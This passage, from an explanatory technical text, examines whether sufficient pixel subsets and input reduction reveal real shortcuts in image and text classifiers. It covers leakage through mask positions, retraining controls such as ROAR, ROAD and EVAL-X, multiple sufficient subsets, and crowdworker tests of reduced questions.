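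| Network | Original, full pictures | Original, selected 5% | New, selected 5% | New, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 92.60 | 53.66 |

On the original test set, a ResNet18 trained on only 51 selected pixels per picture did almost as well as one trained on complete pictures, and about 44 percentage points better than one trained on random pixels. The result also held on the 2,000 newly collected pictures in the same ten classes, where ResNet18 scored 89.49% with selected pixels, 88.89% with complete pictures and 39.45% with random pixels.

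Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are real statistical signals in the benchmark. They argue that the networks' overconfidence alone does not explain the small subsets, because it could not give a new network such high accuracy on unseen pictures.

### What random pixels achieve

The case for selected pixels is much weaker on ImageNet. In the next table, top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is the true one, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true label is among its five highest. In every row, the network was trained and tested on the same kind of picture.

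| Network | Pixels | Top-1 accuracy (%) | Top-5 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Full pictures | 77.21 | 93.53 |
| Inception v3 | Selected 10% | 71.37 | 83.73 |
| Inception v3 | Random 10% | 64.53 | 85.36 |
| ResNet50 | Full pictures | 76.13 | 92.86 |
| ResNet50 | Selected 10% | 65.71 | 80.45 |
| ResNet50 | Random 10% | 55.70 | 79.06 |

Inception v3 scores 71.37% with a selected 10% of each picture and 64.53% with a random 10%. Most of that accuracy therefore comes from the redundancy of photographs, and selection adds about 7 points for Inception v3 and 10 for ResNet50.

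Picture size probably explains why random pixels do so much better here than on CIFAR-10. A random 10% of a 299 × 299 picture is about 8,940 pixels, about as many as in a 95 × 95 picture, while a random 5% of a CIFAR-10 picture is 51 pixels, about as many as in a 7 × 7 picture. Although the pixels are scattered, a network trained on them can learn to estimate what lies between them.

The random baseline also depends on how the networks are trained. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 on a random 10% of ImageNet pixels and reached 63.60% accuracy. That is 8 points above Carter and colleagues' random baseline for the same type of network and 2 points below their result for selected pixels. Because the training procedures differed, the 2-point gap does not measure the benefit of selecting pixels. An auditor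 therefore needs to train the baseline in exactly the same way as the network under test and cannot borrow a figure from elsewhere.

Random pixels also pose a problem for the definition of overinterpretation, because they show that a subset can predict the label and be unreadable to people without being a shortcut. A random 5% of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture predicts the label about five times as well as guessing, and people would probably find it hard to read. By the stated criterion, a network that classifies such pictures overinterprets them, even though the pixels it uses are a fair sample of the whole picture, including the object.

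Inception v3's top-5 accuracy is instead higher with random pixels (85.36%) than with selected pixels (83.73%). When the network trained on random pixels gets the top answer wrong, the true label is among its next four answers in 59% of cases, compared with 43% for the network trained on selected pixels. One would expect this because BackSelect, unlike random sampling, keeps whatever supports the original network's best guess and discards evidence for other labels, so when the guess is wrong, little is left that points to the right label.

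A new ResNet50 reaches 65.71% accuracy on the selected pixels, while the original network reaches 45.14%. The new network must have learned to use something in the masked pictures that the original does not use to classify them correctly. It may be using information in the pixel values, which the original might also use if the grey background did not disrupt it, or it may be using the pattern of gaps. In either case, the new network's accuracy is not evidence about how the original works.

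### How the selection can give away the label

The search keeps the original network's confidence in its predicted label high, so that network's accuracy on its own subsets largely follows from how they were chosen. ResNet18's 94.76% accuracy on selected pixels therefore mostly reflects its 95.17% accuracy on full images.

Carter and colleagues aimed the search at the predicted class because using the true class would have added the right answer to pictures the network had misclassified. That precaution is sound, but ResNet18's predictions are right about 95% of the time. If the choice of pixels reveals the original network's prediction, a new network can score about 95% by working out that prediction, without finding any other evidence for the label.

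Jethani and colleagues give an extreme example of how pixel positions can encode the label. They studied L2X, which jointly trains a selector network that picks pixels and a predictor network that sees only those pixels. When they allowed the selector only one pixel per MNIST image, the predictor still classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the class in the pixel's position, which requires only one position per digit.

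To expose this, they trained a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being kept, so the positions of the kept pixels revealed nothing about the label. They call this check EVAL-X. On the single pixels that L2X had picked, the evaluator's accuracy was 11.4%, close to chance. On chest X-rays with two possible labels, accuracy for L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% under EVAL-X.

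SIS has no trained selector, but it chooses pixels separately for each picture with the predicted class as its target, so the choice of pixels could itself signal the class. There are more than $10^{86}$ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, and a network needs to distinguish only ten classes.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate what positions contribute from what pixel values contribute. They use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a label $C$, a mask $M$ and a masked picture $x'$,

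$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the information about the label that the pixel values add once the positions are known. The second is the information about the label in the positions alone, and the third subtracts any of that positional information that the masked picture hides.

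A flat grey fill hides almost none of the information in the pixel positions, because a network can detect which pixels are grey. Rong and colleagues trained a small network to find the filled pixels, and it made almost no mistakes. The third term is then close to zero, and the information in the positions counts in full. In an extreme case, if a method always kept pixels at the top for one class and at the bottom for the other, a retrained network could classify every image correctly even though the kept values were pure noise.

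They also measured how much label information real masks contain. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 pictures with eight methods based on integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, two ways of scoring pixels from gradients. Then they trained a ResNet-18 on black-and-white maps that showed only which pixels each method had picked. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the best of these maps, compared with about 85% for a network trained on full pictures.

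Some of the information in a mask is relevant to the label. For example, a mask that follows a ship's outline shows the ship's shape, which is part of what the label means. But when a network can score 80% from pixel positions alone, a high score in the retraining test does not show that the pixel values matter.

### Signs of leakage in the published results

Carter and colleagues also trained new networks of one type on subsets chosen by another. The table gives CIFAR-10 test accuracy in per cent for these runs and the same-type runs, and its last row gives each type's accuracy on full pictures.

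| Network that chose the pixels | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.49 | 92.53 | 92.47 |
| ResNet18 | 94.88 | 94.96 | 94.88 |
| VGG16 | 92.05 | 92.57 | 92.60 |
| None (full pictures) | 92.52 | 95.17 | 93.69 |

They interpret this as evidence that the subsets contain signals any network can learn, whatever its design. The results fit that interpretation only after retraining, because networks trained on full pictures mostly misclassify each other's subsets.

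The table also shows that accuracy depends mainly on which network selected the pixels and very little on which network is trained on them. A ResNet20 trained on full images scores 92.52%. It gains more than 2 points when given only the 5% of pixels that a ResNet18 selected, while a ResNet18 loses more than 2 points when trained on the ResNet20's selections. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted test images, the ResNet20's accuracy rises from 69.44% with full images to 75.14% with the ResNet18's subsets.

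A network should not normally do better with 95% of the picture missing. The simplest explanation is that the selection encodes the first network's prediction, and the second network learns to recover it. The prediction could be encoded in the positions of the selected pixels, in a biased choice of pixel values, or in both. The results do not show which, and they do not rule out real signals in the subsets. The 95% score is therefore poor evidence that the selected pixels would predict the label without a network to choose them.

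ImageNet shows a similar pattern on a smaller scale. On subsets chosen by a ResNet50, a new DenseNet-121 reached 65.67% accuracy and a new ResNet50 reached 65.71%. Both are well below the original ResNet50's 76.13% on full images, so the ImageNet subsets do not fully convey the original model's predictions.

Carter and colleagues also tested the new CIFAR-10 networks on full pictures, which contain all the selected pixels but no mask. ResNet20 networks trained on selected pixels scored 21.02%, and those trained on random pixels scored 38.66%. They caution that full pictures are very unfamiliar to a network that has seen only sparse ones. This was true of both groups, but the networks trained on random pixels did better, as would be expected if those trained on selected pixels had relied on the mask.

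The evidence from the other networks is mixed. For ResNet18 the gap was within the variation between training runs (20.86% against 26.05%), and for VGG16 it was reversed (41.63% against 25.73%). When the researchers added random crops and flips to training, networks trained on random pixels did better for all three network types, by 9 to 26 percentage points.

### Removing the important pixels instead

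Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test ("remove and retrain") works in the opposite direction. They rank the pixels of every training and test picture, replace the highest-ranked ones with the average colour, and train new networks on the altered pictures. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly. Retraining lets the networks get used to the grey pixels. With a random 90% of the pixels replaced, their original ResNet-50 scored 0.5% on ImageNet, while retrained networks scored 63.53%.

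They also retrained on only the highest-ranked pixels, as Carter and colleagues did with a different ranking. They found this version far worse at distinguishing good rankings from bad ones. The table shows why, giving the ImageNet accuracy of networks trained on either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked 10% of pixels.

| Ranking | Trained on top 10% (%) | Trained on bottom 10% (%) |
|---|---|---|
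| Random | 63.60 | 63.53 |
| Edge filter | 65.79 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 67.63 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 70.38 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 71.03 | 70.38 |
| VarGrad | 53.38 | 10.41 |

With guided backpropagation, a new network scores 71.03% on the pixels ranked most important and 70.38% on those ranked least important. Because the two scores are so close, the first doesn't prove that the top-ranked pixels are special.

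The sign of the scores explains part of this. These rankings put strongly positive pixels at the top and strongly negative ones at the bottom, and a network may be sensitive to both. But the edge filter, which doesn't use a classifier, gives a similar result. Smooth areas do as well as edges, and both beat random pixels. Perhaps the mask itself provides the shape, because the gaps trace the outlines of objects whether the edges or the smooth areas are removed.

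VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the picture, was among the best methods in ROAR. Removing its highest-ranked 90% of pixels reduced accuracy to 10.41%. Yet keeping only its top 10% gave an accuracy of 53.38%, well below that of random pixels. According to Hooker and colleagues, VarGrad appears to remove whole objects, while other methods remove more scattered pixels. Because neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, a compact patch may be less useful to a new network than the same number of pixels spread over the picture. The pixels most important to the original classifier can therefore do badly in a retraining test, where scattered pixels have an advantage unrelated to that classifier.

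Like the gradient search, ROAR can miss the importance of a cue that appears twice in a picture. Jethani and colleagues point out that the retrained network can also learn to predict the label from the mask itself. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that processing a ranking without using the network or the data can often improve its ROAR score, even though such processing cannot add information about the network. They traced the effect to a bias in favour of blurry masks, which they observed on three benchmarks.

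### Controls for the retraining test

The most direct control for leakage is to repeat the retraining test without the pixel values. The auditor replaces every kept pixel with 1 and every removed pixel with 0, trains a network of the same type on these maps and the true labels, and measures its accuracy on the test maps. Random masks of the same size should give about 10% on CIFAR-10, which checks that nothing else is leaking. If the maps from the search also give about 10%, the network found no usable information in the positions alone. If they give 90%, the retraining test provides almost no evidence about the pixel values.

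Nobody appears to have published this control for SIS or Batched Gradient SIS. Carter and colleagues do not report it, and the masks that reached almost 80% came from other ranking methods, which may leak more or less than these two. Running the control would take little computation compared with what they had already done, because their retraining test had already produced the masks.

A good result on the maps would still leave one kind of leakage undetected. Suppose every picture contains one blue dot and one green dot in random places, and the original network tells ships from frogs by their shape. If the search keeps the blue dot when the original predicts "ship" and the green dot when it predicts "frog", a new network can recover the label from the subset every time the original was right. A network given only the positions would get 50% accuracy, because the dots are in random places.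 Every full picture contains both dots, so colour doesn't help predict the label there.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, offer a general definition that covers such cases. They call an explanation "encoding" if it predicts the label better than its values should allow, and they identify the extra predictive power through conditional dependence. In the example, a blue dot at a given place leaves ship and frog equally likely. Once an observer also knows that the search chose that dot, the label is almost certainly "ship". In symbols, the selection of $S$ encodes the label $y$ if

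$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{the search chose } S) \neq P(y \mid x_S).$$

An evaluator trained on random subsets would expose the trick with the dots, because blue dots appear equally often with both labels in its training pictures. Carter and colleagues had already trained such networks on a random 5% of the pixels, but they do not report testing them on the selected subsets. An accuracy near 95% would mean that the selected pixels predict the label in the ordinary way. An accuracy near 51% would suggest that selection adds little beyond a signal about the original prediction, although a network trained on random pixels might also have trouble with how the selected pixels are arranged.

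Changing the fill can reduce leakage through positions. Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting those that share a side by 1/6 and the diagonal ones by 1/12, and add a little noise. If a neighbour is missing too, the equations for both pixels must be solved together. The filled pixels are much harder to spot than grey ones. For one of their rankings, networks retrained on the top 10% of CIFAR-10 pixels scored 76.86% with a flat fill and 72.83% with the weighted-average fill.

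They call the benchmark ROAD, for "remove and debias". It skips retraining, which cuts the computing time to about 1%, because with the new fill the original network ranked the methods in nearly the same order as retrained networks did. ROAD works well for comparing ranking methods, but an auditor who wants to know whether a subset predicts the label for a new network still has to train one. Song and colleagues also found the bias towards blurry masks in ROAD.

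A subset can pass the evaluator test and still have little to do with the classifier. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows this with film reviews. The researchers used the classifier only to get a predicted label, then picked words by how strongly each is associated with that label in the data. These selections scored well on EVAL-X. If the predicted label is "positive", such a method might pick "superb", and an evaluator would correctly take the word as a sign of a positive review even if the classifier had ignored it.

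## Whether the subset explains the original decision

A subset of pixels can keep a classifier's confidence high even if it played no special part in the decision on the full picture. Chefer and colleagues showed why by running the gradient search on vision transformers with labels unrelated to the pictures. They searched four random photographs from the ImageNet validation set for each of five random labels (gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier). All 20 searches found a sparse set of pixels that the model classified as the random label with over 90% confidence.

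They conclude that the search resembles an adversarial attack, because it can get unexpected answers from a picture. They also conclude that a sufficient subset need not contain the pixels behind the original decision. If the search can find "shovel" in almost any photograph, finding "goldfinch" in a photograph that the network labelled goldfinch is weak evidence of how the network chose that label.

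The 20 searches suggest that looking for a sufficient subset can produce adversarial artefacts. In the original SIS paper, Carter and colleagues presented sufficiency as a way to avoid such artefacts, which they warned could arise from searches for features whose removal overturns a decision.

Still, the experiment is a short illustration in an appendix. Its 20 cases are not independent, because they share four pictures and five labels. Even if they were independent, 20 successes would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. Chefer and colleagues also don't report subset sizes for either the random labels or the labels the networks predicted. If producing "shovel" took 30% of a picture and producing the predicted label took 3%, the search would still have found a real difference between the two.

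The successes do provide some evidence because these searches could have failed. They had to raise a label's confidence from near zero to above 90% just by hiding pixels, whereas a search for the predicted label always succeeds because the full picture already reaches τ.

### Steering the output by hiding pixels

Carter and colleagues argue that their subsets differ from adversarial examples because the pixels are unmodified. The remaining pixels are unmodified, but choosing which pixels to hide can also steer the classifier's output.

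Suppose a classifier labels 1,000-pixel photographs "cat" or "dog". In one photograph, 520 pixels each add 0.1 to the cat score and the other 480 each subtract 0.1. Masked pixels add nothing. The full score is 4.0, which gives "cat" a confidence of 0.982. With τ at 0.9, a score of 2.197 is enough, so any 22 of the cat pixels form a sufficient subset, with a confidence just over 0.9. But any 22 of the dog pixels give "dog" that same confidence. Each subset is 2.2% of the picture and contains only original pixels. A random draw of 22 pixels would reach the cat threshold less than once in a million tries, so either subset could look important.

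Neither subset explains the decision, which came from a narrow majority among all 1,000 pixels. Real networks do more than add up pixels, but they also combine many small pieces of evidence, so a search has many possible subsets to choose from.

The comparison with adversarial examples is also limited, because the search cannot give a pixel a new value. The classifier treats the dog pixels as evidence for "dog", but its confidence on those pixels alone doesn't show how much they mattered when the other pixels were present.

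### Several sufficient subsets for one decision

Some inputs contain more than one sufficient subset for the predicted label. Carter and colleagues work out two simple cases in the original SIS paper. If a classifier's confidence is the maximum of several functions, each of which depends on a separate group of features and reaches τ by itself, SIScollection returns each group as its own subset. If the confidence is the minimum of those functions, it reaches τ only when all the groups are present, so SIScollection returns a single subset containing all of them.

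Having several sufficient subsets makes it harder to say what caused a decision. The toy melanoma classifier has two separate ones, and removing any one of the three features leaves its confidence above 0.9. By the everyday test of causation, a feature caused the diagnosis only if the result would have been different without it, so none of the three did.

*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) uses a theory of causation that handles such cases. A feature's degree of responsibility is $1/k$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest set of features that contains it and changes the decision only when every member is removed. Removing the ruler and the border lowers the melanoma confidence to 0.5, and removing the ruler and the hair lowers it to 0.881. Each of the three features belongs to at least one of these pairs, so each has a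 responsibility of 1/2.

*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) proves that, if a fully masked picture gets a different label from the original, a minimal sufficient subset is one whose masking causes the fully masked picture not to get the original label. This explains why the masked picture doesn't get that label, but the auditor wants to know why the original picture does.

Shitole and colleagues counted how often ImageNet pictures have several sufficient sets of patches. When sets could not share any patches, their widest beam search found one set for 79% of pictures, two for 15%, and three or four for 3%. When two sets could share one patch, at least 31% of pictures had more than one set. Narrower searches found fewer sets, so the widest search probably missed some too.

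The paper's headline figure is higher, at about two separate sets per picture. It comes from a table with a mean of 1.87 and a most common value of 2. The percentages above imply a mean of about 1.2 and a most common value of 1, so the two tables can't both describe the same pictures. It is safer to conclude that a substantial minority of pictures have several separate sets.

The count also depends on the size of the pieces. Only four separate subsets of ten patches fit into a 7 × 7 grid, while a CIFAR-10 picture has room for about 40 separate subsets of 25 pixels. Carter and colleagues looked for one subset per picture on CIFAR-10, so their results don't show how many others there were.

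Shitole and colleagues displayed several sufficient sets at once in a structured attention graph. They chose three sets with as little overlap as possible, removed one patch at a time from each, and showed the confidence after every removal. They tested the graphs on 60 students, who predicted which of two partly covered versions of a photograph would get the higher confidence, for ten photographs. Students with a graph got 8.6 out of 10 right on average, compared with 5.4 for students with an I-GOS heatmap, 5.3 for those with a Grad-CAM heatmap, and 5 expected from guessing. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary, suggests that the heatmaps may have misled people into focusing on a single explanation.

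In a follow-up with new participants, those who saw only the three sufficient subsets scored significantly lower than those who saw the full graph, which also shows what happens when parts are removed. So people understand the classifier's behaviour less well from sufficient subsets alone, even when they see several.

Chockler and colleagues criticise this approach as too permissive because it can return thousands of explanations for one picture. They count a subset only if the classifier still ranks the original label first. But the rule used by Shitole and colleagues, which requires 90% of the original confidence, is stricter for any picture whose original confidence is above 0.56. A subset that passes then gives the label more than half the probability, so the label must rank first. The large numbers of explanations come from the many overlapping ways to combine patches. If any 24 of 49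 patches were enough to pass, and no fewer were, one picture would have about 63 trillion minimal sufficient subsets.

An auditor who stops at the first sufficient subset can miss a possible shortcut, as one of Chockler and colleagues' examples shows. A ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient regions included part of the racket and had a confidence of about 0.23. A third contained only part of the player's shorts and had a confidence of 0.25. This is thin evidence of a shortcut, though, because 0.25 is far below the thresholds used in SIS. Photographs of tennis players without rackets would be a better test.

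### Subsets that other networks do not recognise

If a subset contains a cue that many networks learn from the same benchmark, other networks should also classify the subset correctly. Carter and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the 5% of pixels that the search had kept for one ResNet18. That network classified 94.8% of these masked test pictures correctly. A second ResNet18, trained separately, classified 25.8% correctly, a ResNet20 29.2% and a VGG16 27.5%. Networks trained on full pictures score about 10% on a random 5% of pixels, so the subsets carried some information that the other networks could use, but not much.

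Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that CIFAR-10 contains many different patterns that predict the labels, and that each network happens to learn its own. Alternatively, the search may fit each subset to the quirks of one network, as an adversarial attack does, and those quirks may have little effect on other networks.

Two other results from Carter and colleagues fit both readings. First, new networks trained on another network's subsets classify them well, but the choice of pixels may have revealed the labels. Second, ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks, have larger sufficient subsets than their members do. Carter and colleagues suggest that an ensemble needs several independent cues at once. But if each subset exploited the quirks of one network, averaging would dilute their effect, and the search would also need more pixels.

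The evidence for real differences is clearer on MNIST, where the subsets are easier to read. The original SIS paper compared a convolutional network with a multilayer perceptron, a simpler design that has no sliding filters. Subsets from one network were usually insufficient for the other. For the digit 4, the convolutional network's subsets were mostly short connected strokes, while the perceptron's pixels were spread over the whole digit. The two networks seem to use different parts of a handwritten 4. But they had different designs, whereas the ResNet18 that scored 25.8% had the same design as the network that chose the pixels.

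The grey background makes the comparison harder to interpret. A network may misclassify a subset found for another network because it hasn't learned to associate those pixels with the class, or because the masking pushes it towards its default label. Using networks trained on images with missing pixels would make the comparison fairer.

A further control could help separate the two readings. The auditor would search one network for subsets that produce random labels it did not originally predict, then show those subsets to the other networks. If the other networks gave the target label to 26% of the subsets for predicted labels but to only 10% of the subsets for random labels, the first group would contain shared evidence that the second lacked. If both rates were 26%, the modest transfer on CIFAR-10 would provide little evidence about the original decisions.

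### Comparing the predicted label with other labels

The other-class control measures the problem Chefer and colleagues raised. The auditor runs the same search on each picture for the predicted label and for several others, keeping the threshold, replacement value and batch size the same. The auditor then records whether each search succeeds and how many pixels it needs. The other labels should include the network's second-ranked label as well as random ones, since a photograph of a wolf may contain real evidence for "husky".

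The auditor should compare subset sizes for the same label across pictures, as well as for different labels within one picture, because some labels need far fewer pixels than others. On ImageNet, bearskin hats needed much less of the picture than English foxhounds. A search for "bearskin" in a photograph of a foxhound might therefore return the smaller subset just because that label needs fewer pixels. The auditor could, for example, compare the size of "bearskin" subsets in photographs that the network labelled bearskin and in photographs that it didn't.

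Small subsets are not a sign of sound evidence either. On CIFAR-10, Carter and colleagues found smaller subsets for pictures that a network misclassified than for those it classified correctly, at every threshold they tried. They found this even though the network was less confident on the misclassified pictures, which would normally make the subsets larger.

If searches for other labels mostly fail, or need many times more pixels, the auditor can say that the subset reflects something about this picture and its predicted label. This answers the objection that the search could have found a subset this small for any label, but the network may still have used other pixels. If searches for other labels need about as many pixels, as in the cat and dog example, finding a small subset is no evidence about the decision.

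The control is practical to run. At the speed Carter and colleagues report for ImageNet, searching 320 pictures for five extra labels each would take 50 to 100 minutes on the same ten graphics processors.

### Removing the subset from the full picture

An auditor can test whether the original decision depended on the subset by masking only those pixels and measuring the drop in confidence. The auditor should compare this drop with the drops from masking an equal number of random pixels and from masking a different sufficient subset for the same label.

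The second comparison matters because a subset can contribute to a decision without contributing more than similar subsets. In the cat and dog classifier, masking the 22 cat pixels lowers the confidence from 0.982 to 0.858, which is below τ, while masking 22 random pixels barely changes it. But masking any other 22 cat pixels would have the same effect. So the pixels counted towards "cat", but it would be wrong to call them the reason for the answer.

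If the confidence stays high after the subset is masked, either the network did not use the subset or something else in the picture was enough to replace it. Scattered pixels are especially easy to replace, because masking 25 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image leaves 999, including neighbours with almost the same colours. Masking a small area around each pixel removes more of this duplicate information but also does more damage to the picture, so the random comparison needs to mask areas of the same size.

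Masking every subset in a SIS collection doesn't test whether the subsets explain the original decision, because SIScollection keeps searching until masking them all lowers the confidence below τ. The share of the picture that the collection covers is more informative.

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, divide pictures into sufficient and necessary pixels and report that the pattern varies between classifiers. They also define explanations that must receive the same confidence as the original picture. This condition is useful because CIFAR-10 networks were on average more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures.

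There are many intermediate cases between a grey background and the full picture. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) defines an explanation relative to a set of situations, and Chockler and colleagues take that set to be all the partly covered versions of a picture. An auditor can sample from these by always keeping the subset and hiding each remaining pixel with a probability of one half. The cat and dog classifier ranks "cat" first in about 90% of samples when no subset is kept, and in about 98% when the 22 cat pixels are always kept. When the 22 dog pixels are always kept, it ranks "dog" first in only about 28% of samples, although those pixels give "dog" a confidence of 0.9 on grey. The gap between 90% and 98% is a better measure of the cat subset's influence on the decision about the full picture than the subset's confidence on a blank background.

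### Changing the suspected cue in realistic pictures

If the subset suggests a cue that people can name, the auditor can change that cue in realistic pictures instead of masking. Researchers did this with the source tags on horse photographs and the ink around moles.

The auditor should test the effect of both removing the cue and adding it. If a subset for "traffic light" consists of sky, the auditor can replace the sky in photographs of traffic lights and add the original kind of sky to street scenes without traffic lights. An unrelated edit of the same size, such as a change to the road surface, shows how much editing alone disturbs the network. If "traffic light" becomes less likely without the sky and more likely with it, and the unrelated edit has little effect, the auditor can say that the network uses the sky in realistic pictures. If only adding the sky has an effect, the sky can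 produce the label, but the original photographs probably contained enough other evidence for it. If neither removing nor adding the sky has an effect, the subset probably worked only because of the mask, or the auditor misidentified the cue.

Photographs that already have the cue without its usual label, or the label without its usual cue, need no editing. Chefer and colleagues used test sets of this kind instead of SIS. One of them, ObjectNet, deliberately varies the camera angle and where objects are. A medium-sized vision transformer labelled 81.5% of the ImageNet validation pictures correctly, but 35.1% of those in ObjectNet. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 1,500 pictures with outlines of the objects, so that its relevance maps moved from the background to the object. Its accuracy rose to 42.2% on ObjectNet and fell slightly, to 80.3%, on ImageNet.

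The transformer seems to have relied too much on backgrounds, because training it to rely on them less made it better at recognising objects in unfamiliar settings. But the fine-tuning also encouraged the network to use more of each object and to be more confident, so reduced reliance on backgrounds may not account for the whole gain. A test-set score also doesn't identify the cue behind any one decision. An auditor can use such a test set to check whether a classifier has a general problem, and targeted edits to check a particular cue.

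Many CIFAR-10 subsets are harder to test because nobody can name what they show. An auditor could copy the 25 pixels of a "ship" subset into the same positions in a picture of a frog, then compare the effect with that of copying 25 random pixels from the ship picture. If only the selected pixels push the network towards "ship", they have some influence on its prediction even among other pixels. This test can't show that the pattern would matter in an ordinary photograph, because the copied pixels appear as coloured specks on the frog picture.

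### Repeating the search with other seeds and backgrounds

A subset that changes whenever the auditor repeats the search is a poor basis for a claim about particular pixels. The auditor should repeat the search first on the same network, breaking ties at random, and then with a different replacement for the removed pixels. Shitole and colleagues found small sufficient sets for more ImageNet pictures when they blurred the removed patches than when they blackened them. They suspect that black patches create false edges that lower the network's confidence.

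The auditor then needs to know how much overlap to expect by chance. Two random sets of 51 pixels from a CIFAR-10 picture share about 2.5 pixels on average. The baseline is higher if the search selects some positions more often than others, as the gradient search did with edges on CIFAR-10. Comparing subsets from different pictures gives a baseline that includes this bias. Measuring overlap in small blocks instead of single pixels avoids treating two neighbouring pixels as a complete disagreement.

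If the subset stays in the same place on one network under several replacement values, the auditor can say that it doesn't depend on one background or on tie-breaking. It could still be one of several sufficient subsets, and only the removal and editing tests show whether the decision depended on it. If the subset moves, the network may have many sufficient subsets, or the search may be responding to the mask. Whichever is true, the auditor can report that small sufficient subsets exist but should not name any one of them as the evidence the network used.

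Training the same design again from different random seeds tests whether a cue is specific to one classifier. A cue that appears in most of the copies probably comes from the data or the design, so retraining is unlikely to remove it. If the cue appears in only one copy, it may be an accident of that training run, but it can still cause errors if that copy is in use. An auditor who has confirmed the cue by editing pictures should therefore report it even if no other seed produces it.

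## Audits of text, program code and protein models

A nine-word question has 512 subsets of words, while the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture have more than $10^{308}$ subsets. An auditor could test every subset of a short question, and a search that removes words has much less room to exploit a network's quirks than one that hides pixels. Even so, language networks give confident answers to fragments that people can't interpret, and researchers disagree about whether those fragments are shortcuts.

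### Input reduction

Input reduction deletes the least important word from a text again and again, for as long as the network's answer stays the same. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, define the importance of word $x_i$ as the confidence lost by deleting it,

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i}),$$

where $y$ is the network's answer to the full text and $x_{-i}$ is the text without the word. Measuring this takes one run of the network per word, so they estimate it from the gradient. A language network represents each word by an embedding $e_i$, which is a list of numbers. The estimate is the dot product of the embedding and its gradient:

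$$g(x_i \mid x) \approx e_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(y \mid x)}{\partial e_i}.$$

If a word's embedding is (0.5, −1.0, 0.2) and the gradients are (0.04, 0.01, −0.05), the products are 0.02, −0.01 and −0.01. They add up to 0, so the search would treat the word as unimportant even though changing any number in the embedding would change the output.

Batched Gradient SIS uses the same formula, apart from the sign, to rank pixels, with colour channels in place of the numbers in the embedding. The formula estimates the effect of setting the embedding to zero, whereas input reduction deletes the word and closes the gap. Feng and colleagues report that using this estimate selected the same words as testing every deletion. Deleting words avoids having to choose a replacement value, but a one-word question is still unlike the questions in the network's training data.

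After each deletion, the search recalculates the importance of the remaining words. It stops before the first deletion that would change the answer, so, unlike SIS, it can miss a smaller subset that further deletions would reach. To reach shorter texts, Feng and colleagues added beam search, which tries each of the $k$ least important words as the next deletion from each partly reduced version. When $L$ words remain, they set $k$ to $\max(1, \min(5, L-3))$. A nine-word question starts with five candidates for deletion, has three when six words are left, and has one when four or fewer are left.

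Input reduction has no confidence threshold. In one example from SNLI, it shortened the sentence "Two man is dancing on the street" to "dancing". The network still labelled this a contradiction of the paired sentence, but its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706, which would be too low for a SIS search with τ at 0.9.

### Reducing a question to "did"

Confidence can also rise when input reduction removes words. SQuAD is a reading-comprehension benchmark in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a given passage. One passage says that John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in a lighting system, but that Tesla spent the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" The network DrQA gives the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction removes every word of the question except "did", DrQA gives the same answer with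 a confidence of 0.91.

The passage stays complete, so "did" is sufficient only together with the passage. A network that picked the most prominent phrase in this passage could give the same answer to almost any question about it. An empty question is the natural control for this. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with newer networks and found that 40% of the reduced SQuAD questions were empty, so the passage alone was enough in those cases.

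Another example from Feng and colleagues is more troubling because its passage contains two plausible answers. The Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. For the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the search removes "Broncos" first. The question no longer identifies a team, but the network still answers "Stanford University" with a confidence of about 0.9. An auditor could replace "Broncos" with "Panthers" in the full question to see whether the answer changes. If it does, the network uses the team's name when it is present and defaults to Stanford when it is missing. If the answer stays the same, the network ignores the name. Feng and colleagues do not report this test.

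### What people make of the fragments

Feng and colleagues took 200 correctly answered examples from each of three tasks and showed the originals to one group of crowd workers and the reduced versions to another. The third task, VQA, asks questions about pictures. Other workers saw the original next to two short versions, one made by input reduction and one made by deleting random words, and picked the one they preferred.

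| Task | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, reduced (%) | Preferred reduced to random (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
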